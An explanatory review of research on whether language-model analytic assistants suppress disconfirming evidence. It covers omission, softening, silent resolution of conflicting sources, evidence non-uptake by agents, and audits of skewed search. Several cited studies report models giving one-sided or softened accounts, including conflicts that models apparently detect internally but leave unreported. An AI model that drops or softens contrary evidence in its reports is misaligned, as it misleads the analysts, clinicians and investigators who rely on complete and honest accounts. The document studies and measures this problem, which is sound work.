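# Do language model analytic assistants suppress disconfirming evidence?

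## What counts as suppressing contrary evidence

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in answer to a written request. An *analytic assistant* is a language model that finds, sorts, summarizes or weighs evidence for a person who must reach a judgment. Intelligence analysts, physicians, security teams and researchers now use such assistants. The assistant usually starts with a question and more material than anyone has time to read, such as patient notes, security alerts or journal articles. It then writes a page or two that the person reads instead of most of the originals.

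Anyone who works this way relies on the assistant to pass on the items that count against the conclusion they are leaning towards. *Suppression* means that the assistant drops or softens those items at a higher rate than comparable supporting items. The term does not imply intent, and it applies whether the difference comes from the model's training or the wording of the request.

### Five points of loss

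An item can drop out at any of five points: search, triage, summary, weighing and the final report.

Evidence lost during search is the hardest to notice, because nothing in the finished text shows that it is missing. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in research agents, which are language models that run a series of searches on their own and write up the results. An early document that supports one answer can lead the agent to write similar queries, open more documents of the same kind and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The write-up may then summarize every document faithfully and cite it correctly, yet reach a different conclusion from the one that the available documents support as a whole.

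*Triage* means sorting incoming items into those to read or act on and those to set aside. A person may never see a contrary item that is set aside. At the summary stage, the assistant reads the item but leaves it out of the summary. In weighing, the assistant keeps the item but gives it too little influence on the conclusion. The last step, turning working notes into finished prose, can lose information that every earlier step preserved. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a system that merges automatically logged data with a user's own account. When the two disagree, the software keeps both facts and flags the conflict, but the prose of its final report doesn't label which source supports which fact.

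Small differences at each step add up. If every step retains 95% of supporting items and 90% of contrary ones, then after five steps 77% of the supporting items and 59% of the contrary ones remain. The gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 18, but a test of the summary step alone would detect only the 5-point difference.

### Diagnosticity and the weight of one item

*Disconfirming evidence* is evidence that is less probable if the hypothesis in question is true than if a rival is true. An item can therefore be compatible with a hypothesis and still count against it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the item under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. An item's *diagnosticity* is how strongly it separates the hypotheses, and it is greater the further the ratio is from 1.

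Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of internal CIA articles, illustrates the idea with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but barely helps identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one. Doctors can miss this in practice. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a 44-year-old man with masses in his brain whose doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, but who turned out to have a tumour. He felt better on steroids, and the team may have read too much into that. Steroids also relieve the symptoms of brain tumours with swelling, so the improvement did little to separate the two diagnoses.

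Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns likelihood ratios into a judgment:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes tests of this rule by CIA analysts. For each new item of evidence, the analysts supplied only the likelihood ratio, and a computer used the revised odds as the prior odds for the next item.

In an invented case, a warehouse has burned down, and an investigator wants to know whether an electrical fault (H1) or arson (H2) caused the fire. The prior odds are even. Nine reports mention old wiring, flickering lights and the like, and each favours H1 by 1.2 to 1. In the tenth, a laboratory confirms petrol in debris from two separate rooms, which favours H2 by 20 to 1. Together, the nine weak reports favour H1 by 1.2⁹ to 1, or about 5.16 to 1, and the tenth divides those odds by 20.

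| What reaches the investigator | Odds of H1 | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| One of the nine weak reports missing | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Laboratory report present, but reading like 2 to 1 evidence | 2.58 | 0.72 |
| Laboratory report missing | 5.16 | 0.84 |

Dropping one report in ten reverses the judgment, provided it is the right one. Dropping any of the others hardly matters.

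Multiplying the factors is valid only if the reports are independent once a hypothesis is assumed true. If all nine repeat one electrician's remark, their combined factor is 1.2, not 5.16, and the probability of H1 on the full file falls to about 0.06. In that case, an assistant is right to merge the duplicates.

The ratio also depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Zlotnick imagines a large power moving troops towards a small neighbour's border. If the alternative to invasion is "no hostile intent", the movement is strong evidence of invasion. But if earlier threats have already convinced the analyst that the only plausible alternative is heavy pressure short of invasion, the movement is almost equally likely under both hypotheses and the ratio falls to about 1. Whether an item counts as contrary evidence therefore depends on the choice of hypotheses, so a fair test of an assistant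 has to fix them beforehand.

### Measuring omission against a baseline

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't prove suppression. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared hospital discharge summaries written by language models with physicians' own. The physicians' summaries contained 6,301 facts that the evaluation could trace to the underlying evidence. A general-purpose model omitted 4,210 of them, about two thirds, and a medical model omitted 3,601. But the general-purpose model also included 3,574 supported facts that the physicians' summaries lacked, so much of the apparent loss was a difference in which facts the summaries included.

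A useful measure of suppression has to compare how often an assistant omits evidence on each side. The *differential omission rate* is the share of disconfirming items the assistant omits minus the share of matched supporting items it omits. If an assistant omits 18 of 40 disconfirming items (45%) and 10 of 40 matched supporting items (25%), the rate is 20 percentage points. An even-handed assistant scores around zero, even if it omits a lot. One that discarded a random half of every file would lose the laboratory result half the time, which is a serious failure of selection but not suppression.

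The most similar published measure comes from law. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, either with no assigned role or in the role of a judge, prosecutor or attorney. They subtracted the inclusion rate of facts unfavourable to one party from that of favourable facts, which is equivalent to subtracting the omission rate of favourable facts from that of unfavourable ones. In criminal cases, summaries with no assigned role leaned towards the defence by 0.047 or 0.048, depending on which model did the grading. Summaries in the defence attorney's role leaned that way by only 0.012 or 0.041. The variation between set-ups was about as large as the scores themselves. The procedure does not pair favourable facts with unfavourable ones of similar length or position, so a small lean could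 come from the way judges lay out a decision.

Matching on position matters because models use some parts of their input more than others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that many models ignore material from the middle of a source, and *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) makes a similar point about the order of whole documents. The effect can be slight. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), average similarity between summary and source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for opening sections and from 0.822 to 0.842 for middle ones. But if the contrary findings in a set of test files are in the middle, even a slight position effect will look like suppression.

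Length, repetition and source quality also affect whether an assistant includes an item in its summary. Some part of a long passage is more likely to be included than a one-line result, and a claim that appears in the abstract, discussion and conclusion has three chances to be picked up. Leaving out an anonymous rumour while keeping a signed laboratory report is good judgment, whichever side each supports. Controls should also match in diagnosticity, because a competent assistant should keep an item with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 more often than one with a ratio of 1.2 to 1. If it keeps both equally often, the raw rates look fair even though the assistant is failing to favour the stronger evidence.

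The cleanest control is the same item with its direction reversed. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this control for a different question, whether models favour information in one language over another. Each of its 240 pairs of test texts contains two conflicting surnames, and the language of each surname switches between the two texts. Language explains a model's answers if it returns the surname in the same language both times, but not if it returns the same surname both times. To test for suppression, an experimenter could write two versions of the warehouse file, one in which the laboratory confirms petrol and one in which it rules petrol out, keeping the wording, place and source otherwise alike.

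### Four forms of loss

Suppose the laboratory wrote, "Tests confirmed petrol in debris from two separate rooms." In *outright omission*, the assistant leaves this finding out entirely and writes, "Witnesses and maintenance records point to an electrical fault."

*Softening* keeps the item but weakens it, as in "One laboratory result suggests that some petrol may have been present." *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes replacing verbs such as "confirmed" or "proved" with "claims" or "suggests", or adding a distancing word such as "supposedly", while keeping the core claim. A count of omissions would score this sentence as a success because the item is still there. In the table above, softening could account for the difference between 0.21 and 0.72. Cautious wording is correct when the evidence is weak, so a slant can only be shown by comparing how the assistant words equally strong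 supporting items.

*Silent resolution* is reporting one side of a conflict between sources without mentioning the conflict. If a fire officer's first inspection had found no petrol and another source had reported some, the assistant might write only, "Investigators found no petrol at the site." *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of question answering over company documents, includes a case in which a memo puts an event on October 28 and a website notice moves it to October 29. A failing answer states October 28 as fact. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the grading label "conflict missed" for answers that blend contradictory sources into one unqualified conclusion.

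Models may well detect conflicts they do not report. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether two instructions were compatible, but mentioned it in only 22% of ordinary task answers. The paper tested conflicts between instructions rather than evidence, so the result applies here only by analogy.

*Evidence non-uptake* happens when an agent obtains a piece of evidence but does not use it in its later reasoning. For example, an agent might note that a laboratory result has arrived, then go on to inspect the fuse box because it still suspects the wiring, without considering what the result showed. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found non-uptake in 68% of the step-by-step records of agents doing scientific tasks. They counted ignored results whether they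 supported or contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so the figure does not show whether agents ignore contrary evidence more often than supporting evidence.

### Confirmation bias, premature closure and the opposite error

One way such losses can arise is through what researchers on human judgment call *confirmation bias*, which is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes it from an attorney's deliberate case-building, since psychologists usually mean a selectivity that the person is unaware of. People with the bias may still notice contrary evidence, but they often look for ways to discredit it or explain it away.

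*Premature closure* is settling on a conclusion before the available or obtainable evidence warrants it. Medical writers emphasize different parts of this definition. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* defines it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis, while Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, describes ending an encounter before gathering the critical data.

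Confirmation bias is treating evidence in a way that favors a particular conclusion. It differs from premature closure, which is ending an investigation too early. An investigator shows confirmation bias if he reads all ten warehouse reports but dismisses a contrary result by assuming, without checking, that the laboratory mixed up its samples. A colleague who signs off after the fourth report shows premature closure, even if she read those four fairly.

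Premature closure and confirmation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. When that finding came at the start, diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 and reading time did not change significantly. The researchers take the faster reading as a sign of premature closure but concede that confirmation bias could also produce it. Similarly, when a language model leaves out evidence, anyone can count the missing items but must infer the process behind the omission.

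The student experiment also illustrates the opposite error, giving a weak or false contrary item too much weight. The conspicuous finding was evidence against the right answer, and the students would have done better to rely on it less. In the warehouse case, suppose that petrol turns up in 80% of such samples after arson and in 4% after an electrical fault, which gives the 20 to 1 ratio. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the laboratory contaminated the samples, in which case petrol would appear whatever the cause of the fire, the probabilities become 82% and 13.6%. The ratio then drops to about 6 to 1, and the probability of H1 on all ten reports rises from 0.21 to 0.46, so presenting the petrol result as decisive would also mislead the investigator.

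Doubt about a source is therefore legitimate, but it needs grounds other than the report's conflict with a favored hypothesis. Zlotnick observes that analysts tend to judge a report by their current opinion of the hypothesis. For example, those who thought the Soviet Union would never ship missiles to Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who said they had seen missiles there. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which sets out a procedure for rating evidence against several hypotheses at once, recommends rechecking the accuracy of the few items that decide the question. An assistant can support that check only if it passes on each of those items with its source and any reason to doubt it.

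Researchers can study whether assistants suppress contrary evidence in several ways. Controlled tests, in which researchers plant conflicting items and count how many the assistant keeps, come nearest to measuring a differential omission rate, though mostly for summaries. Audits of search and triage cover losses that occur before the assistant writes a summary. Experiments that present a model with evidence against an answer it favours test how it weighs that evidence. Records of agents at work show non-uptake and early stopping in longer tasks, but usually lack matched controls. Case reports can establish that a particular loss happened, but not how often such losses occur. People working alone also lose contrary evidence, so anyone deciding whether to use an assistant needs the comparison that trials with human analysts provide.

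## Controlled tests of summaries when sources disagree

In a controlled test, researchers choose every document that the model receives, so if a claim in the documents is missing from the summary, the model must have dropped it while writing. Most of these experiments use documents that conflict with each other and count how often the summary includes both sides. They detect silent resolution well but suppression less well, because the model usually has no hypothesis to favour, so neither side counts as the contrary one. None of the experiments below compares contrary items with supporting items matched for length, position and strength.

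### Two answers in one text

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* tests a very simple conflict between sources. The researchers added a sentence to one real news article saying that John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, and a sentence to another saying that it was John Ashwren. The band and both singers are invented, so a model can't know the answer from its training. The researchers then asked 12 models who the original lead vocalist was.

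Nearly every answer gave one name without mentioning the other. GPT-5.2 never named both people in 2,400 trials with texts of about 1,000 words, and did so 13 times with texts of about 25,000 words. The best result at either length was GPT-5-mini's on the short texts, where it named both in 23 of 2,400 trials. Some smaller models also had trouble finding either name in the long texts. Yi-1.5-9B missed both in 1,316 trials.

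The wording of the question explains part of this. It ended with "Answer with only the full name", which leaves little room to report a conflict. With short texts, GPT-5.2 named both people in 1,113 of 3,000 trials (37%) without that sentence and in 2 of 3,000 with it. Without the sentence, GPT-5-nano named both in 12% of trials with short texts but only 0.4% with long ones. An analyst can unintentionally impose the same restriction by asking for a one-line answer or a table with one cell per fact.

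The researchers also ran reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before answering, at the lowest reasoning setting. They cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, where leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them and given room to reason. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models may also do better on the plain question.

Language strongly affected which name survived when the researchers swapped the languages of the two sentences. In long texts, GPT-5-mini chose the English sentence over the Russian one in both versions 93 times, and the Russian over the English 4 times. Each language pair has 120 comparisons (24 pairs of texts, with the question asked in five languages), so language decided 97 of 120, or 81%. The paper concludes that language decides fewer than one case in ten, but it divides those 97 cases by 1,200,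 the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs together. Over all ten pairs, language decided 635 of GPT-5-mini's 1,200 comparisons, or 53%.

Most of the models disfavoured information in Russian, although they had no special difficulty finding a Russian sentence when nothing contradicted it. Many also preferred information in the language of the question. An analyst who asks in English about a file where only the Russian-language source disagrees is therefore at particular risk of not being told about the disagreement.

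### A silent resolution in a drug recall

Ordinary summaries also omit conflicts between sources, even though they have more room than a one-name answer. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) gives an example based on several news articles about a drug recall. In one article, the company attributes an impurity in the drug to an outside solvent supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trace the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. Three of the articles describe the recall as Class I, the FDA's most severe tier, and one advises patients not to stop taking the medicine without talking to a doctor.

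A language model asked to summarize the articles with citations wrote that regulators had issued a Class I recall, that there was "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", and that patients should consult their doctors. The summary omits the regulator's finding about the Ohio plant, which a reader would need to judge whether the company was at fault. It also leaves out the article's attribution of the supplier explanation, "the company said", so a claim by the party with the most to gain from it reads like an established fact.

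A reader who checks the citation will not discover the problem. The citation points to three paragraphs of the article containing the company's statement, and those paragraphs mention the solvent supplier. The only flaw the reader could notice is that the advice to patients comes from a different article.

Guan measured how often summaries include conflicts between sources, using DiverseSumm, a collection of 245 news stories with about ten divergent articles each. A conflict counted as included only if the summary gave both sides and attributed each to an article that asserted it. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 included 18% of the conflicts when asked directly for a summary with citations. The figure was 22% for an existing method that selects passages and then writes from them, and 61% for Guan's own system, which used the same model for its writing.

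The system does this by handling conflicts before it writes any prose. The model first breaks each article into single claims and copies a supporting quotation for each. Ordinary text-matching software then searches the article for each quotation, and the system discards any claim whose quotation it cannot find. Next, the system groups claims that state the same thing. Grouping could easily hide a conflict, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" look alike to software that compares wording, so the system merges claims only after checking that each implies the other. Without that check, the precision of the grouping falls from 90% to 71%.

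Next, a classifier checks for contradictions between groups. In the recall example, it gave the solvent-supplier and Ohio-plant groups a 0.91 probability of contradicting each other. The system is set to keep both sides. The model then writes the summary from the selected claims and must end every sentence with labels that link to the exact words in the articles. A final check repairs or drops sentences that those words do not support.

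This process costs about eight times as much as a direct request, takes 75 seconds instead of 10, and still misses 39% of the conflicts. The definition of a conflict is a more serious limit for analytic work, because it requires two documents to give mutually exclusive values for the same attribute of the same event. Much disconfirming evidence doesn't meet that definition. The petrol in the warehouse does not contradict a report of old wiring, so it would not count as a conflict to be flagged. The system would then have to select the laboratory report on other grounds, one of which is how many documents make the same claim.

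Guan also had three graduate students check 255 claims from each system against the cited text. When the citation was a whole passage, they needed 31 seconds per claim and found 68% of the claims fully supported. With Guan's short extracts, they needed 9 seconds and found 89% fully supported. But the screen showed them only the text that the summary had cited. Someone checking the recall summary this way would have confirmed the solvent supplier faster but still not have learned about Ohio.

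### Earlier sources and repeated sources

When a summary favours one side, the order of the documents helps to determine which. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, assembled 5,781 sets of conflicting sources and tested seven models on them, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the sets that call for a summary, they estimated each source's contribution to the text using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. A small separate model scores how probable the summary's wording is, given some of the sources. A source's contribution is the average rise in that score when the source is added to those already included, across all the orders in which the sources could be added.

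The researchers published the shares for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the seven models. The last column below gives the share the first source would contribute if all sources counted equally, based on the average number of sources in a set.

| Kind of conflict | First source's share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Different people with the same name | 69.0% | about 34% |
| Different levels of detail | 38.4% | about 19% |
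| Opposing perspectives | 35.0% | about 22% |

The first source dominated in all seven models, and randomly reordering the sources did not remove its advantage. Larger models drew on the sources somewhat more evenly. The researchers scored unevenness from 0, when all sources contribute equally, to 100, when one source contributes everything. With two sources, the score is the gap between their shares, so a 65% to 35% split scores 30. On opposing perspectives, GPT-5 scored 29.8, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31.0 and Llama-3.1-8B 36.9.

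An uneven summary can be accurate in everything it includes. On the same task, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had an unevenness of 34.5, but the sources supported 92.5% of its claims. A summary can also draw equally on two sources without mentioning that they disagree. Evenness is the right goal only when the sources deserve equal weight, which Yang and colleagues assume for their summary tasks. A perfectly even summary of the ten warehouse reports, for example, would give the laboratory one tenth of the space.

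Within a single document, the preference for early material is weaker. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on summarizing 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. It is an earlier version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. It counted a summary as biased if it was clearly more similar to the first third of the text than to the middle third. By this measure, 4.0% to 7.6% of summaries were biased, depending on the model and the type of text. Position may have mattered less because single interviews and reviews rarely contain two rival answers to one question.

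Models also favor claims that are repeated. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, in which models tended to rely on whichever planted statement appeared more often. It also cites Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition could lead models to prefer an unknown or unreliable source to a highly credible one. Changing the prompt did not fix this, but further training reduced it. The same tendency would favor a claim that appears in nine reports, even if all nine repeat one electrician's remark.

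Contrary evidence can be false, as it is in some of Yang and colleagues' data. One set concerns whether a drug that activates a particular enzyme reduces lung scarring in mice. A genuine finding indicates that it does, and two invented passages written like research abstracts contradict it. The best model, GPT-5, picked the right answer in sets of this kind 61.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assistant that simply gave more weight to contrary evidence would do worse on such sets.

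### Asking for the disagreement

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions given to the model. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) studies how different language editions of Wikipedia describe the same disputed events. One is the 1462 night raid by Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, on the Ottoman sultan's camp. The researchers extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and had a model match conflicting claims, such as whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination. A model then wrote summaries under four different instructions, and another model instance scored them from 0 to 1.

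| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each side and do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model often settled the dispute by adopting one side's version. With each of the other three instructions, it kept the conflict, though only one explicitly told it to. Asking for a historian's account was enough. This is encouraging, but the test covered one event and used a model as the judge. The summarizing model also started from claims that an earlier step had already paired as conflicting, which an analyst with unsorted documents wouldn't have.

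A prompt also can't preserve a conflict that is missing from the documents. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on another battle, between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian version of events. A model could summarize that article accurately and still leave the reader unaware of any dispute.

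Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take the decision about what to include away from the writing model. They worked with film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. A model first records each critic's verdict on seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and pacing. A program then looks for the set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with all the critics taken together:

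total disagreement = f(distance from critic 1, …, distance from critic n)

Here, f is the rule for combining the distances. The writing model turns the resulting verdicts into sentences and the sentences into a paragraph. For comparison, the researchers gave each model all the reviews at once and asked it to combine them into one summary.

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how well each summary preserved the contrasts between critics, on a scale of 1 to 10. The separate merging step helped the weakest models most, raising Llama-3.2-3B from 1.18 to 6.42 and Llama-3.1-8B from 3.25 to 6.79. Stronger models' scores changed little, with Qwen3-14B going from 6.36 to 6.71 and Qwen3-4B from 6.68 to 6.63. GPT-5 scored 6.66 when it combined the reviews directly. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films and found that GPT-5's summaries distinguished majority from minority views most systematically.

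So a capable model can keep dissent when the task calls for it. Film reviews may be an easy case, though, because it is normal for a summary of reviews to say that critics were divided. Suppose that seven critics praise a script and three pan it. If the program merges the reviews by simply counting disagreements, "good" conflicts with three reviews and "bad" with seven, so the program chooses "good" and omits the dissent unless it also reports how close the vote was. Critics may deserve one vote each, but the merging step would need more care with other kinds of evidence, such as a laboratory report and a rumour, that don't deserve equal weight.

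Yang and colleagues tried to reduce unevenness by adjusting the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations with each source alone and then with all the sources together. While the model was writing, they pushed its activations in a direction given by the difference between the single-source average and the combined result. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced unevenness on opposing perspectives from 36.9 to 27.7 and raised accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions where the right answer depends on dates. Results for GPT-OSS-20B were less consistent. Unevenness fell from 39.8 to 28.8 on people with the same name but rose from 21.8 to 24.0 on levels of detail. The method requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a commercial assistant through its website can't apply it.

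### Lost reasons, qualifiers and tone

A summary can keep a conclusion but omit the information that would let a reader question it. Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, looked for such omissions in summaries of 1,049 legal decisions in which trained annotators had marked the sentences stating the issue, the court's reasons and its conclusion. Their method breaks each marked passage into single facts and has a model check whether the summary includes them. In one case, a court upheld a warrant to search a house. Llama-3.1-8B's summary included both facts about the conclusion but only one of the three about the legal test, and it left out that the police were looking for weapons and that the case involved an attempted armed robbery.

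The eight models in the study were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best of them covered about 73% of the important argument in the legal decisions, against 98% for the human-written summaries, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. On 40 scientific articles, the gap narrowed to 80% against 84%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Argument makes up 74% of the scientific articles but under 8% of the legal decisions. Contrary evidence is often a small part of an analyst's file too. However, the study does not separate arguments for the winning side from arguments against it, so it shows that the models' summaries omit arguments but not whether they omit opposing arguments more often.

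Aghaebe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peters and Chin-Yee on summaries of scientific research that overgeneralize, stating findings more broadly than the original studies did. Losing a qualifier in this way can have the same effect as omitting a contrary result. If a trial found that a treatment worked in patients under 60 but not in older ones, summarizing the result as "the treatment worked" omits the evidence against using it in a 70-year-old.

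Summaries can also change a text's tone. Alessa and colleagues had a model classify each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed in 21.86% of cases on average. They treat such changes as a risk to readers because psychologists have found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Most changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. In news interviews, between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative text neutral, while 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral text negative. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These changes look like a general flattening of tone with a fair amount of noise, since a tendency to soften bad news would not by itself turn neutral texts negative or positive texts neutral. The percentages are shares of all texts, so they do not show whether negative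 texts were more likely to lose their tone than positive ones.

People still write better summaries than models do by some measures. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. One collection was DiverseSumm, the set of conflicting news stories that Guan used. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence.

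The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so including more text does not explain their higher ratings. But the ratings cover overall quality, and a summary could score well on informativeness while omitting the one dissenting article. It is still unknown how often a person summarizing the drug recall would have left out the Ohio plant.

### Why one account tends to win

Frequency and position are the causes with the most direct evidence, because researchers have varied how often a claim appears and where. Neither fully explains silent resolution. Each name appears once in the Cinderfax test, so repetition can't explain the choice. Position could explain why a model picks Delcroft over Ashwren, but not why it doesn't mention the disagreement.

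Another possible cause is a learned preference for one coherent account. Models can report conflicts when the request invites it, as both the Cinderfax question and the Wikipedia instructions show, so inability is at most part of the explanation. Models may also detect conflicts that they don't report, as they did with the conflicting instructions in *Silent Arbitration*. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether a model was processing conflicting or consistent sources from its internal activations alone. For most kinds of conflict, the classifier scored above 0.85 in the middle and later layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

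The classifier may have achieved that result partly by detecting shorter inputs, because the researchers made many of the consistent sets by deleting the conflicting sources. Length can't fully explain the result, though, because the classifier stayed near chance on news articles that conflict only in emphasis and selection, where sources had also been deleted. The near-chance performance on those articles is also a concern for analysts, because reports commonly select different facts without contradicting each other, and a model that doesn't represent the difference internally is unlikely to mention it.

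How a model would acquire a preference for one account is less clear. Developers often train models on ratings of their answers, and Liu and colleagues found that raters give the best models credit for coherence. A summary is easier to make coherent if it gives one account than if it also reports a dispute. But none of these experiments changed a model's training to see whether silent resolution became more or less common, so the idea that training on ratings produces this preference remains a plausible guess.

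None of the three causes depends on which hypothesis an item supports. They lead to suppression when the contrary items in a file tend to be rare or late, as they often are. A correction usually comes out after the story it corrects, and fewer outlets carry it. If an analyst loads the documents in date order, the original claim appears earlier and more often, and a model that favors neither hypothesis will tend to leave out the correction.

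## Audits of search and triage before the summary

In the tests above, researchers chose every document the model read. An assistant that chooses its own reading can mislead through that choice, even if its summary is accurate. Suppose an archive holds 40 reports on the warehouse fire, 20 favouring an electrical fault and 20 favouring arson. The assistant opens six, and five of them favour the fault. It can truthfully write, with accurate citations, that most of the reports it read favour an electrical fault, but the reader can't tell from this that the archive is evenly divided.

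To detect such a skew, an auditor has to know what the assistant could have read as well as what it did read.

### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Xiao and colleagues call the documents available for a question its *candidate pool*. Each document has a score from −1 to 1. The sign shows which side the document supports, and the size shows how strongly. The average score of the whole pool indicates the conclusion that the available evidence supports. The average score of the documents an agent opened indicates the conclusion its report will probably reach. If every report on the fire scores 1 or −1, the pool averages 0 and the six opened reports average 0.67.

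In practice, nobody has scored the documents that the agent left unopened. The audit therefore starts with a statistical model's prediction of every document's score, made before the search begins. It then corrects the average prediction using the model's errors on the documents that the agent did open:

estimate = average predicted score + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

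K is the maximum number of search rounds and N is the number of documents in the pool. For each opened document, p is the probability that the agent would choose it, and s is the probability that the search would last until that round. Dividing by p offsets the agent's preferences. If the agent chose at random from 40 reports, each would have a probability of 0.025, so the error on a report that it had a 0.1 chance of choosing counts a quarter as much. Dividing by s makes up for the documents that the agent never reaches when it stops early. The correction is erratic when the agent has read only a few documents, so the researchers applied only about half of it in their main tests.

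They tried the audit on Open Deep Research, a publicly available research agent, using 36 claims with documents for and against each. The agent searched the same documents under two rankings, one with supporting documents first and one with opposing documents first. The table shows the results after it had read two documents.

| Estimate of what the pool supports | Average error | Wrong direction | Change between rankings |
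|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.57 | 49% | 0.58 |
| Prediction alone | 0.24 | 33% | 0 |
| Prediction with correction | 0.23 | 31% | 0.07 |

The last column is the best evidence that the order of search results matters. Both runs in a pair began with the same query and used the same random draws, so the difference of 0.58 came from the ranking. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had produced different queries. The researchers imposed the rankings, so the result shows how far document order can move an agent, but not whether agents lean towards one side without that intervention.

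Much of the agent's error in the other two figures for the documents read could be sampling noise, because two documents are a very small sample. If a pool is evenly split between scores of 1 and −1, a person who draws two documents at random will get both from the same side half the time. That person's average error will be 0.5, and the direction will be wrong in 50% of cases.

The correction also adds little to the prediction here. On 200 medical questions, where the agents read four documents each, the audit reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.158. In a test with up to ten rounds of search, the audit's error was 0.31, higher than the 0.28 from assigning every question the same typical score.

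The method gives a single estimate only if the agent has some chance of choosing every document. When part of the pool is out of reach, it gives a range. In one simulation, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range would then be about 1.93 wide on a scale that is 2 wide, which rules out almost nothing. An auditor of a search on the open web also does not know what the pool contains.

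### Separating choice of documents from stopping

A good estimate of the pool average doesn't show what skewed the search. If the audit works, it corrects two searches with opposite biases to the same average, so comparing the corrected estimates doesn't reveal the biases. Xiao and colleagues prove this and measure the causes in a separate experiment. They compared letting the agent choose documents with choosing them at random, and letting the agent decide when to stop with stopping after ten rounds. They ran all four combinations on 200 medical questions, with two models and three repeats, for a total of 4,800 searches.

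The effect of the agent's document choices was fairly consistent when the researchers repeated a question, with an agreement score of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. The effect of its stopping decisions scored only about 0.10, even though the agents stopped after about five rounds on average. How an agent chooses documents therefore seems to skew the results for a given question in a repeatable way, while early stopping seems to add mostly random variation. Neither score measures whether the agents favoured a hypothesis they already held.

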